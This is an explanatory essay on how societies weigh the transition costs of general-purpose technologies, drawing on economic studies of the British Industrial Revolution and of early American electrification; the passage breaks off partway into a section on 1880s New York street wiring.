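# How societies weigh the costs of a general-purpose technology against its benefits during the transition

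## What is a general-purpose technology, and why does its arrival impose costs?

A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of an economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the internet are the usual examples, and each took decades to change how people worked across whole economies. The transition is the period between a technology's first wide use and the time when institutions, skills and other investments have adjusted to it. Some people lose their work during this period, some are injured by machines that nobody yet knows how to run safely, and some breathe smoke from factories they have no connection to. These transition harms often arrive before the gains and fall on people other than those who benefit, so societies have to decide how much harm to accept, how fast to go and whom to compensate.

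### Which technologies count

Most later definitions of a general-purpose technology use three criteria from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg: the technology is used in many sectors, it keeps improving, and its users invent things with it. Computers meet all three. Banks, farms and hospitals run on them, chips have become steadily faster and cheaper, and users have built things that no computer maker had in mind, such as online booking.

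The third mark accounts for much of a general-purpose technology's economic effect. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast such technologies with the light bulb. Output per hour grew faster while people were buying their first bulbs. Once everybody had them, output per hour stayed at its higher level but its growth fell back. With a general-purpose technology, users' own inventions keep growth up for much longer.

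The list in the U.S. National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors and the internet. Some scholars count only steam, electricity and, with less confidence, information technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, argue for a wide class that includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, which each had a single use but served nearly the whole economy. The historian Alexander Field doubts that the category is useful. He points out that a felt-tipped pen has many uses but hardly matters, while the cotton gin had one use and mattered a great deal. Bekar and colleagues reply that a pen has many close substitutes, whereas nothing could replace electricity in most of the things it now powers, but they concede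 that the boundary is a matter of degree.

Statistical tests have not settled the matter. Petralia (2018) reports that Moser and Nicholas, using company patents from the 1920s, rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. If a test excludes electricity, the test is probably at fault. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* presents a harder problem for the theory. It compares electric power in the factories of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general boost to productivity.

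Bekar and colleagues think the definition of a general-purpose technology should not require an economic boost or upheaval. Their best example is the laser. Shops, hospitals and astronomers all use lasers, and many later inventions depend on them, yet they fit into the existing economy without much disruption. If economists defined general-purpose technologies by the disruption they cause, they could not ask whether one might arrive without disruption.

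Federal Reserve economists present evidence that artificial intelligence appears to have all three marks of a general-purpose technology (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), writing before generative AI had spread, disagreed. They see AI as a growing infrastructure made of many technologies, so they think a concept meant for a single technology fits it badly.

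### Why the gains come late

When a firm buys a new kind of machine, the purchase is usually the smaller part of the investment. The firm must also train people, change its procedures, find out which products the machine makes possible, and perhaps put up a different building. American factories took a generation to rearrange their floors around electric motors. Accountants record the machine as an asset, but they record most of the other investment as running costs or not at all.

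*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) works out how adopting a general-purpose technology affects total factor productivity, which is output divided by the combined labour and capital that statisticians can measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It adopts a new technology and, for two years, moves 20 workers off production to write software and reorganise the work. The firm forgoes 40 units of goods to build the new systems, which return 10 per cent of that, or 4 units, every year from the third year.

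| Period | Goods sold per year | New systems built per year | Productivity as measured | Productivity with the systems counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 onwards | 104 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

In the first two years, a statistician sees 100 workers producing 80 units of goods and concludes that productivity has fallen by a fifth. The firm is still producing 100 units of value, but 20 of them are in a form that nobody counts. From the third year, the statistician sees 100 workers producing 104 units and credits the extra 4 to higher productivity, but they are the return on an uncounted asset. If that asset's services are counted as an input, inputs and output both equal 104, and productivity is unchanged. Measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. Because the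 example holds the firm's real efficiency constant, the whole J is measurement error. A useful technology will also raise real efficiency.

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in yearly growth as

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here λ/z is the value of a dollar's worth of equipment once a firm has installed it, together with the unrecorded assets that go with it. The share of output that goes into the equipment is zI/Y, and the last bracket is the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose each dollar of software is worth three once installed, software takes 2 per cent of output, and investment in it grows 15 per cent a year while the capital stock grows 5 per cent. Statisticians then understate productivity growth by (3 − 1) × 0.02 × (0.15 − 0.05), or 0.4 percentage points a year. The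 error disappears once investment grows at the same rate as the stock. The correction is large for software but negligible for research, on which firms have spent steadily for decades. In the version published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level, after allowing for the hidden assets that accompany computers and software.

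They estimate the size of those assets from share prices, assuming that investors pay for assets that accountants leave out. The estimate is only as accurate as investors' valuations, so in a bubble the method would count overpricing as capital.

Whether the productivity dip is a real loss or a statistical error affects how much a transition costs, and there is now evidence of real losses. Using Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds that plants using one standard deviation more AI had total factor productivity 1.33 per cent lower. A second method, designed to isolate the causal effect, gave a loss of roughly 44 per cent among plants on the margin of adopting. That estimate is fragile, since an earlier draft put it at about 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity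 paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, but the direction of the effect is firmer. Unfinished stock piled up in the adopting plants, and older plants dropped management routines that had served them well, which accounts for about half of their loss. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster.

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that American productivity growth slowed at the start of both the electrical era, which they date from 1894, and the information technology era, which they date from 1971. Researchers disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity growth. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against a ten-year average of 1.4 per cent, and Brynjolfsson, who also co-founded an AI consulting firm, sees this as the start of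 a "harvest phase". Carollo and colleagues find that the pickup mostly predates the current AI tools.

### Why the costs come early and fall unevenly

The firm in the table chose to invest and expects a return, but many of the people who bear the costs of a transition made no such choice.

Displacement is the replacement of people's work by machines, whether or not those people later find other work. It lowers labour's share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), following the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, contrasts displacement with the creation of new tasks for people, which raises labour's share again. The telephone, for example, created work for operators, and computers created work for software designers. Displacement happens sooner because an inventor can sell a machine that does an existing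 job as soon as it works, since the job, the customers and the wage it saves already exist. A new task has to wait until somebody has thought of it and somebody else has learned to do it. The people who learn it are often much younger than the displaced workers and live in other towns.

Britain's hand-loom weavers experienced both forces, in an unlucky order. Cheap machine-spun yarn first lowered the price of cloth, which increased demand for weavers and raised their wages. Then the power loom arrived. Kishtainy writes that by the middle of the nineteenth century, Manchester's weavers were barely surviving on collapsing wages and 18-hour days. New tasks became a strong force only in the second half of the century, after decades in which output per worker grew while real wages barely rose, a period the historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause. The AI-using factories studied by McElheran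 and colleagues show a small modern version of the sequence. They shed labour at first, but over four years employment in AI-using firms grew by 0.8 per cent while employment in the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5 per cent. The surveys track businesses rather than individual workers, so they don't show whether the workers who left were the ones who came back.

Accidents come early for a different reason. People write safety rules largely from experience with accidents. In 1865, when steam had been in wide use for decades, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. American mechanical engineers issued their standard boiler code only half a century later. Engineers learned from every explosion in between, but the people on board had not agreed to be harmed so that others could learn.

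Another cost is external harm, a loss to third parties whom nobody has to compensate. Suppose a mill saves £100 a year by burning dirty coal, and the smoke costs the neighbours £150 in ruined washing and damaged lungs. If the owner doesn't have to compensate them, burning the coal is profitable for him but a net loss to the town. The harm tends to be worst early on because a law that makes the owner pay requires somebody to notice the damage, trace it to the smoke and win the argument in court or parliament. Economists do not count a price rise itself as external harm, because sellers gain what buyers lose. For example, Carollo and colleagues find that building data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips. That is a loss to other buyers, including people who want a cheap phone, but a gain to the chip sellers.

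### Adding up the gains and losses

Governments commonly weigh such effects by cost-benefit analysis. An analyst lists everyone a decision would affect and puts a money value on each effect, usually the most a winner would pay for it or the least a loser would accept as compensation. The analyst weights uncertain effects by their probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a £10 million accident counts as a £100,000 cost, and then subtracts the total costs from the total benefits.

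Because the effects come in different years, the analyst first converts them all to present values, which is called discounting. A sum X that arrives in t years is worth X/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate. At 3 per cent, £1 million in fifty years is worth about £228,000 now; at 7 per cent, about £34,000. Economists discount partly because money invested today would grow in the meantime, and partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Some also discount simply because people prefer to have things sooner, though many philosophers think this is no reason to give later generations less weight.

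The discount rate can determine whether a transition is worth making. A technology might cost a country £100 million a year for ten years and then bring in £40 million a year for ever. At 3 per cent, the present value of the costs is about £853 million and that of the gains is £992 million, so the country should go ahead. At 5 per cent, the costs are £772 million and the gains £491 million, so it should refuse.

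Whatever rate the analyst uses, the result is a single total that doesn't show who bore the costs. The usual justification for relying on that total is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Vilfredo Pareto's older test requires that somebody gains and nobody loses, and hardly any new technology would pass it.

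Suppose power looms in a town cut the yearly income of 100 hand-loom weavers from £30 to £12 each, a total loss of £1,800. Five thousand households each save half a pound a year on cloth, and the mill owner makes an extra £500, so the winners gain £3,000. They could fully compensate the weavers and have £1,200 left over, so the looms pass the test. The looms would pass even if the winners kept the whole £3,000 and left the weavers with two-fifths of their former income, because the test requires only that the winners could compensate them. It also gives a pound the same weight whether it buys a household extra cloth or a weaver bread.

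Hicks defended the compensation test by arguing that if a society keeps accepting changes that pass it, the losses will fall on different groups at different times, and over a long enough period nearly everyone should be better off. That is plausible for a run of small changes, but much less so for a fifty-year-old weaver whose only trade has gone and who will not live through many more such changes. The winners are also unlikely to pay compensation voluntarily when each household's share of the gain is half a pound and it doesn't know any weavers. A government could tax the gains and give the money to the weavers, but if the gains follow the J-curve, there may be little to tax in the years when the weavers most need it. Kaldor himself thought that whether the losers should actually receive compensation was a political question, on which economists, as economists, could hardly give an opinion.

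## What did the Industrial Revolution cost British workers, and when did they gain?

Output per British worker rose by about 40 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Estimates of the rise in the average real wage (the quantity of goods a wage can buy) over the same period range from 12 to 46.5 per cent. The lowest estimate implies that two generations of workers saw little of the growth they produced, while the highest implies that wages kept pace with output. This dispute dates back to Friedrich Engels' *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, published in 1845, and concerns only the average worker. Hundreds of thousands of people did much worse, and wage statistics leave out some of the heaviest costs, such as early deaths and children's labour.

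### Allen's case

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, put the pessimists' case in numbers. He took output from the estimates of Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley and wages from Charles Feinstein's index, the series that economic historians then used most. From 1780 to 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900 wages grew faster, by 123 per cent against 90 per cent for output. His yearly growth rates date the gap more closely:

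| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Wages stagnated during the thirty years when mechanised industries first became large enough to affect the national figures. Meanwhile, the share of national income going to owners of capital rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, and the yearly return on their capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half.

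Allen thinks that the stagnation and the later rise in wages were parts of one process. In his model, new techniques act like extra workers, so a machine that lets one person do the work of two in effect adds a second worker. These effective workers need equipment, as well as houses and streets, since industrial jobs drew people into towns. Employers could do little to economise on this capital. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily employers can replace one with the other, was about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, a 10 per cent fall in wages relative to the cost of capital leads employers to use only about 2 per cent less capital per worker. When invention sped up after 1800, capital therefore became scarce, and income shifted towards the people who owned it.

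The second half of the model concerns saving. Surviving household budgets suggest that working families on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all investment came out of rents and profits. His estimate is

investment ÷ national income = 0.138 × landlords' share + 0.196 × capitalists' share

If landlords and capitalists each receive 20 per cent of national income, investment is 6.7 per cent of that income. If the capitalists' share rises to 40 per cent and the landlords' falls to 12, investment is 9.5 per cent. Higher profits paid for more capital, and by about the middle of the nineteenth century the capital stock had grown large enough for the new techniques. After that, wages rose in line with output.

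Allen fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the stagnation between those dates and roughly what happened up to 1913. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate in the model, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he let productivity grow faster but kept the population constant, wages nearly kept pace with output, because savings were not needed to equip a growing workforce. He concludes that wages could not have risen with productivity in the early decades, because workers would have spent the money that the economy needed as savings. That conclusion assumes that only property owners could save, which matters a great deal to whether the costs were avoidable.

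### What workers made and what they bought

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes Allen's figures, although they rest partly on his own earlier work. He finds that Allen's method, correctly applied, gives output growth of 39 per cent rather than 46. Newer estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues give 38.4 per cent. His more important objection is that Allen calculated real wages by adjusting money wages for the cost of what workers bought, such as food, fuel and rent. That shows how well workers lived, but calculating labour's share requires the prices of what they produced.

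Suppose a weaving mill pays each worker 10 shillings a week to make 20 yards of cloth, which sells for a shilling a yard. Workers receive half of what the mill earns. Better machines then double each worker's output to 40 yards, and the price of cloth halves to sixpence a yard. The mill still earns 20 shillings per worker and pays out 10, so labour's share is still half. The wage now buys twice as much cloth, but it buys no more bread or lodging than before, because those prices have not changed. A historian who compared what the wage buys in bread with the doubled output would wrongly conclude that labour's share had fallen to a quarter.

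In symbols, labour's share is the wage bill divided by the value of output:

labour's share = (w × L) ÷ (p × Y) = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

Here w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y the quantity of output and p its price. The share therefore changes by the growth factor of the real wage divided by that of output per worker, provided both use p as the price of output. Allen's headline figures give 1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.77, a fall of about 23 per cent. Crafts's figures for 1770 to 1850 give 1.653 ÷ 1.543 = 1.07, a rise of about 7 per cent. These calculations cover different years, so the table also applies the formula to Crafts's data for Allen's period.

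| Data | Period | Real wage | Output per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's headline figures | 1780–1840 | × 1.12 | × 1.46 | down 23% |
| Crafts, wages at workers' living costs | 1780–1840 | × 1.21 | × 1.38 | down 13% |
| Crafts, wages at the price of output | 1780–1840 | × 1.44 | × 1.38 | up 4% |
| Crafts, wages at the price of output | 1770–1850 | × 1.653 | × 1.543 | up 7% |

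The second and third rows differ only in the price index. Both use money wages from Feinstein, the source of Allen's headline wage figure. (Allen's own series for labour's share falls by less than 23 per cent, because he used a revised cost-of-living index that puts the rise in real wages at about a fifth.) The result in the last row depends partly on its end year, since 1850 was a high point. Crafts puts labour's share at 61 per cent in 1770, 56 per cent in 1800, 65 per cent in 1850 and 60 per cent in 1860, so there was no lasting change.

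Crafts's case on labour's share is stronger than Allen's. The necessary price index did not exist when Allen wrote, and other evidence supports Crafts, including a later study by Allen himself. In that study, Allen used tables of social classes and their incomes from the period and estimated labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Profits rose from about 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but the share going to landlords as rent fell by almost as much.

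This also weakens Allen's account of how inequality paid for investment. With Crafts's shares for 1770 and 1840, the saving equation above predicts that investment rose only from 6.4 to 7.3 per cent of national income. Allen's figures show a rise from about 6 per cent in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. The comparison is a little unfair to Allen, who fitted the equation to his own shares, but with Crafts's shares the equation leaves most of the increase unexplained.

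Crafts's figures still show a pause in living standards, though a milder one. By 1830, output per worker was 25 per cent above its 1770 level, while wages adjusted for the prices of what workers bought were up 14 per cent. Part of the difference went abroad, because Britain sold foreigners more and more cheap cotton cloth without getting cheaper food in return. An index of the goods that Britain could import for a given quantity of exports fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840.

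Crafts thinks the slowness of growth is a bigger puzzle than its distribution. Total factor productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year before 1830. Steam, the general-purpose technology of the age, raised annual growth in output per worker by about 0.02 percentage points between 1800 and 1830, and by 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. There was therefore little to share out in the early decades. Meanwhile, the population was growing three times as fast as it had before 1770. Crafts estimates that if this growth had affected wages as it would have in earlier centuries, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, they rose by 12 per cent.

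Other historians think wages rose faster than Allen or Crafts allows. Crafts reports that wages rose 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840 by Gregory Clark's estimate and 35 per cent by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's, compared with 12 per cent by Feinstein's. Allen replies that even Clark's series contains a pause, and that the model fits it almost as well. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates.

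The 35 per cent comes from *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018). Most wage series start from a day's pay and assume that everybody worked 250 days a year. *Unreal wages?* instead uses 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year, from 1260 to 1850. By its estimate, a day labourer would have needed to work fewer than 150 days a year to earn as much in the Middle Ages, and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Earlier historians had therefore understated what industrial workers earned in a year. But a worker who goes from 250 days to 310 earns 24 per cent more without any rise in the daily rate, so some of the extra income that Humphries and Weisdorf find came from giving up days of rest.

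### The hand-spinners

These averages mostly follow men, but the largest group to lose its work was female. Before the machines, women spun wool, cotton and flax into yarn at home, around farm work and in seasons when there was none. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, which summarises Schneider's 2026 article in *Past & Present*, estimates that hand-spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8 per cent of the population. An earlier version, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (Schneider, 2023), put it at up to a fifth of all women and children. Machines raised a spinner's output more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and by the 1830s factories did all the spinning.

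Nobody counted the unemployed, so Schneider reconstructed what happened from more than 200 written sources. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and recorded the work available in the places he passed through. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief sent questions to parishes, and 1,563 replied. Of these, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 per cent (some of them the same parishes) reported only seasonal work, and 14 per cent reported none. Several blamed the loss of spinning, although the commission had not asked about it.

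Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources. In Young's day all of them had work for women, and over 40 per cent had spinning work. In the 1830s none had spinning work, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work. The new mills could not have absorbed the spinners, since in 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population held the factory jobs that the machines had created, and more than half of those jobs went to men and boys.

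The evidence has limits, some of which Schneider states. It records whether a parish had work, but not how many women had none or how long each went without. Perhaps a tenth of the parishes in England and Wales replied, and because the commission was about poverty, places with a problem to describe may have been more likely to reply. Other work besides spinning had also disappeared by 1834. Threshing machines had taken much of the winter farm work, a grievance behind the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, though mostly men had done that work. The matched parishes are the strongest part of the case because they show the same places before and after.

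Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, give a much more favorable account of what happened to the spinners. They quote the historians John and Barbara Hammond, who wrote in 1919 that expanding trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work to spinning machines, mainly into weaving. Some spinners certainly became weavers. But the number of handloom weavers in the cotton trade rose by about 200,000, from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Even if displaced spinners had taken all of those places, half a million would have had to look elsewhere. Most of the new looms were also in Lancashire, while spinners lived all over the country.

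### The handloom weavers and Ricardo's change of mind

The weavers' story is better known because they were numerous, concentrated and vocal. Cheap yarn brought them a boom in the twenty years or so before 1800, when they earned excellent money, by some accounts for a four-day week. Allen argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that these high earnings helped end the boom, because the more a weaver cost, the more a machine that replaced him could save. Inventors could therefore profitably sell crude power looms that nobody would have bought if weavers had been cheap.

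A handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, according to the series that Acemoglu and Johnson use. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week throughout 1806 to 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income would buy an average of 281 pounds in weight of plain foods such as flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat around 1800, and 103 pounds around 1820. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, and petitioners have reason to exaggerate, but contemporaries with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

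Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the collapse, but before 1820 it seems to have been only part of the cause. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. By the mid-1820s a power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms. At that speed the looms of 1820 would have done the work of about 106,000 weavers, and they were probably slower. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 to 240,000, because the work was easy to learn and a loom cost little. Competition among this growing number of weavers probably did much of the early damage. Power looms, which numbered at least 100,000 by 1833, then made recovery impossible.

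Even so, handloom weavers were slow to leave the trade. Some preferred working at home in poverty to factory discipline, but until the 1820s there was also little other work in Lancashire. By the 1830s many were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. About 200,000 to 250,000 handloom weavers remained in the early 1830s, and 43,000 in 1850.

David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the time, watched this happen and changed his mind about machines. The first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) did not mention that machinery could harm workers, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not reduce the demand for labour. By then he sat on the committee that dealt with poor relief, and the weavers' protests were reaching their height. In August 1819 troops broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform in Manchester,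 which became known as the Peterloo Massacre. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to the *Principles*, "On Machinery", withdrawing his earlier opinion.

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist starts each year with £13,000 for wages, and his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves him £2,000 to live on. One year he sets half of them to build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. He is as rich as before, but he can now employ fewer than half of his workers. Ricardo thought that cheaper goods and higher savings could later restore the demand for labour, and he still opposed discouraging machinery because he feared that capital would go abroad. Acemoglu and Johnson cannot identify the moment that changed his mind. Some scholars credit a pamphlet by John Barton, but Acemoglu and Johnson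 think the weavers' distress is the likelier cause, because Ricardo had rejected Barton's argument in 1817.

### Death, smoke and children's work

Moving from the countryside to the new towns shortened many people's lives. In a 1998 article, Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the 1830s and 1840s was 29 to 30 years in towns of more than 100,000 people, compared with about 40 nationally. They described this as a collapse from earlier levels and attributed it to towns outgrowing their drainage and ratepayers refusing to pay for improvements.

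Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, disputes the collapse in life expectancy. The low figure for the 1830s came from Glasgow's burial records alone, and the one for the 1840s from life tables for Liverpool and Manchester, the two deadliest cities in England. Davenport found that life expectancy in seven large English cities averaged 33 years in 1838 to 1844, ranging from 27 in Liverpool to 38 in Bradford, and was still 33 in the 1860s. Deaths did rise around the 1830s, she finds, but mainly among children aged one to four. They also rose in rural Devon and in Stockholm, a city that was hardly growing. She therefore suspects that a more dangerous strain of scarlet fever was the cause.

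Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport*, argue that scarlet fever came too late to have caused the turning points in urban death rates. It had no significant recorded effect until the 1840s and killed the most people in the 1850s, a decade or more after those turning points. Davenport defended her account in a further reply in 2021.

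Both sides accept that large towns were far deadlier than the rest of the country and did not become steadily healthier until the 1870s. Industrial towns compare better with the towns of earlier centuries than their reputation suggests. Life expectancy in London was perhaps 18 to 22 years in the early and middle eighteenth century. Industry may have affected mortality mainly by moving millions of people into places that had always been dangerous, at a time when those places had stopped getting healthier.

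Industry also exposed people to dangerous coal smoke. Nobody measured air pollution in the 1850s, so *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy* (Beach and Hanlon, 2018) estimates it from the number of people in each district who worked in each industry and the coal that each industry burned per worker. Because smoky districts might also have been poor or crowded, which would have raised deaths anyway, the paper compares places just downwind of heavy coal users with similar places just upwind. The downwind places had more deaths. An increase of one standard deviation in coal use raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 per cent, and industrial smoke accounted for about a third of the gap in death rates between town and country.

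Air pollution from coal cut life expectancy by more than 5 per cent in the most polluted cities, such as Manchester and Sheffield, according to the Economic History Society's *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* (2018). That was a loss of more than a year and a half for a child born in Manchester in the 1850s. In a separate working paper, Hanlon estimates that the increase in industrial coal use between 1851 and 1900 cut life expectancy by at least another 0.57 years.

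Humphries's study of more than 600 autobiographies by working men found that child labour also increased in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and that boys commonly started work at around ten. Mill owners wanted children to work their machines because they were small and cheap to hire, but most working children were on farms and in workshops. Children went to work because their fathers' earnings were low or uncertain, their families were large, or a breadwinner had died early. A child's wage raised the family's income that year, but the child lost schooling and often health, so income alone overstates the family's gain.

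### When relief came

Parliament first limited children's hours in cotton mills, in laws of 1802 and 1819, but nobody enforced the limits effectively. The Factory Act of 1833, passed about sixty years after the first water-powered spinning mills opened, banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and created four inspectors to enforce the rules. An 1842 law barred women, girls and boys under ten from working underground in mines. In 1844 Parliament limited younger mill children to half a day's work plus schooling and made owners fence dangerous machinery, but it also lowered the minimum age to eight. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills, and in 1867 Parliament extended the rules to many other factories. None of these laws protected children on farms or in domestic service, who far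 outnumbered those in the mills.

For the average worker, higher wages came at about the same time as the main Factory Acts. Real wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860 in Allen's series, and by 1.01 per cent in the one Crafts uses. On Crafts's figures, earnings adjusted for the prices of what workers bought were only 14 per cent above their 1770 level in 1830 and 49 per cent above it in 1850. Someone who began work in 1780 would have been about 70 by 1840, if still alive, and would have seen the faster growth only late in life. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute part of the delay to politics. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, so even where machines raised output, workers had little means of claiming a share.

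Clean water and sewers took longest to arrive. In *New Perspectives on the Contribution of Sanitary Investments to Mortality Decline*, Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023) compared English towns' sanitary spending with their death rates. Between 1845 and 1884, towns that invested more in water supply had larger falls in deaths among infants and children. After 1880, investment in sewers was associated with a fall in deaths from all causes, and the size of the effect depended on how much a town had also spent on water. Average life expectancy in Davenport's seven cities reached 35 years in the 1870s and 39 in the 1890s.

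Few of the women who had lost their spinning work lived to see any of this, and the work did not come back. Schneider thinks its disappearance helped create the family with a single male breadwinner. In the parishes of 1834, women had little paid work to leave, which is hard to reconcile with some historians' belief that women chose to leave it because they preferred housework or leisure. The share of British women in paid work did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

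## What harm did electrification do, and how was it reduced?

In 1899, twenty years after Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power used by factory machinery. By then electricity had already killed people in the street and set buildings on fire. It later eliminated one of the most common jobs for young women, and coal-fired power stations polluted nearby air until well after the Second World War. Engineers, insurers and governments dealt with some of these harms much sooner than others.

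### Why factories took forty years

The economic historian Paul David explained the slow productivity gains, the long flat stretch at the start of what economists now call the productivity J-curve, in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In the passages that Pethokoukis quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), David says the gains were slow because factories were slow to electrify, and that factories were slow to electrify because of the cost of replacing steam- and water-powered plants that still worked.

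In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts from the shafts drove the machines below. The whole system ran all day however few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, work stopped everywhere. Friction in the shafts and belts used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, according to engineers' estimates that Devine (1983) collected in *From Shafts to Wires*. Owners had to place machines in rows under the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

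The first factories to use electricity, from about 1883, simply replaced the engine with a motor. In the 1890s some owners began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A few gave every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive, but this became common only in the 1920s.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving American factory machinery |
|---|---|
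| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

Cheaper power gave factories little reason to switch to electricity. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so the switch saved less than 1 per cent of costs. The larger gain came from arranging machines in the order of the work. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electrically driven factories often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

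To get the full gain from electrification, a factory owner usually needed a new building, ideally on one storey, and an architect who knew how to design it. Few architects knew how until they had worked out the details in many kinds of factory. Electricity was also too expensive for many owners until prices fell substantially between about 1914 and 1917. Much of the delay made financial sense, because an owner with a sound steam mill would have lost money by scrapping it in 1900.

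Once firms did invest, in the prosperous 1920s, productivity jumped. American manufacturers had raised output relative to their labour and capital by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 they raised it by more than 5 per cent a year. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) found that 13 of 14 major industry groups sped up, which suggests a common cause, and that capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most. David and Wright don't credit electricity alone. The war and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 had cut off the supply of cheap European labour, and hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to reorganise work and keep experienced people. That may be why *Can general purpose technology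 theory explain economic growth?*, which compared five countries, found no general boost from electric power.

### New York, 1888 to 1890

Electrification caused accidents long before it raised productivity. In the 1880s private companies strung telegraph, telephone and lighting wires above city streets, and hardly anybody checked their work. The wires that fed arc lamps, which lit streets and large halls with a harsh glare, carried thousands of volts. If a normally harmless telegraph wire sagged onto one of these, it could kill anyone who touched it, even several streets away.

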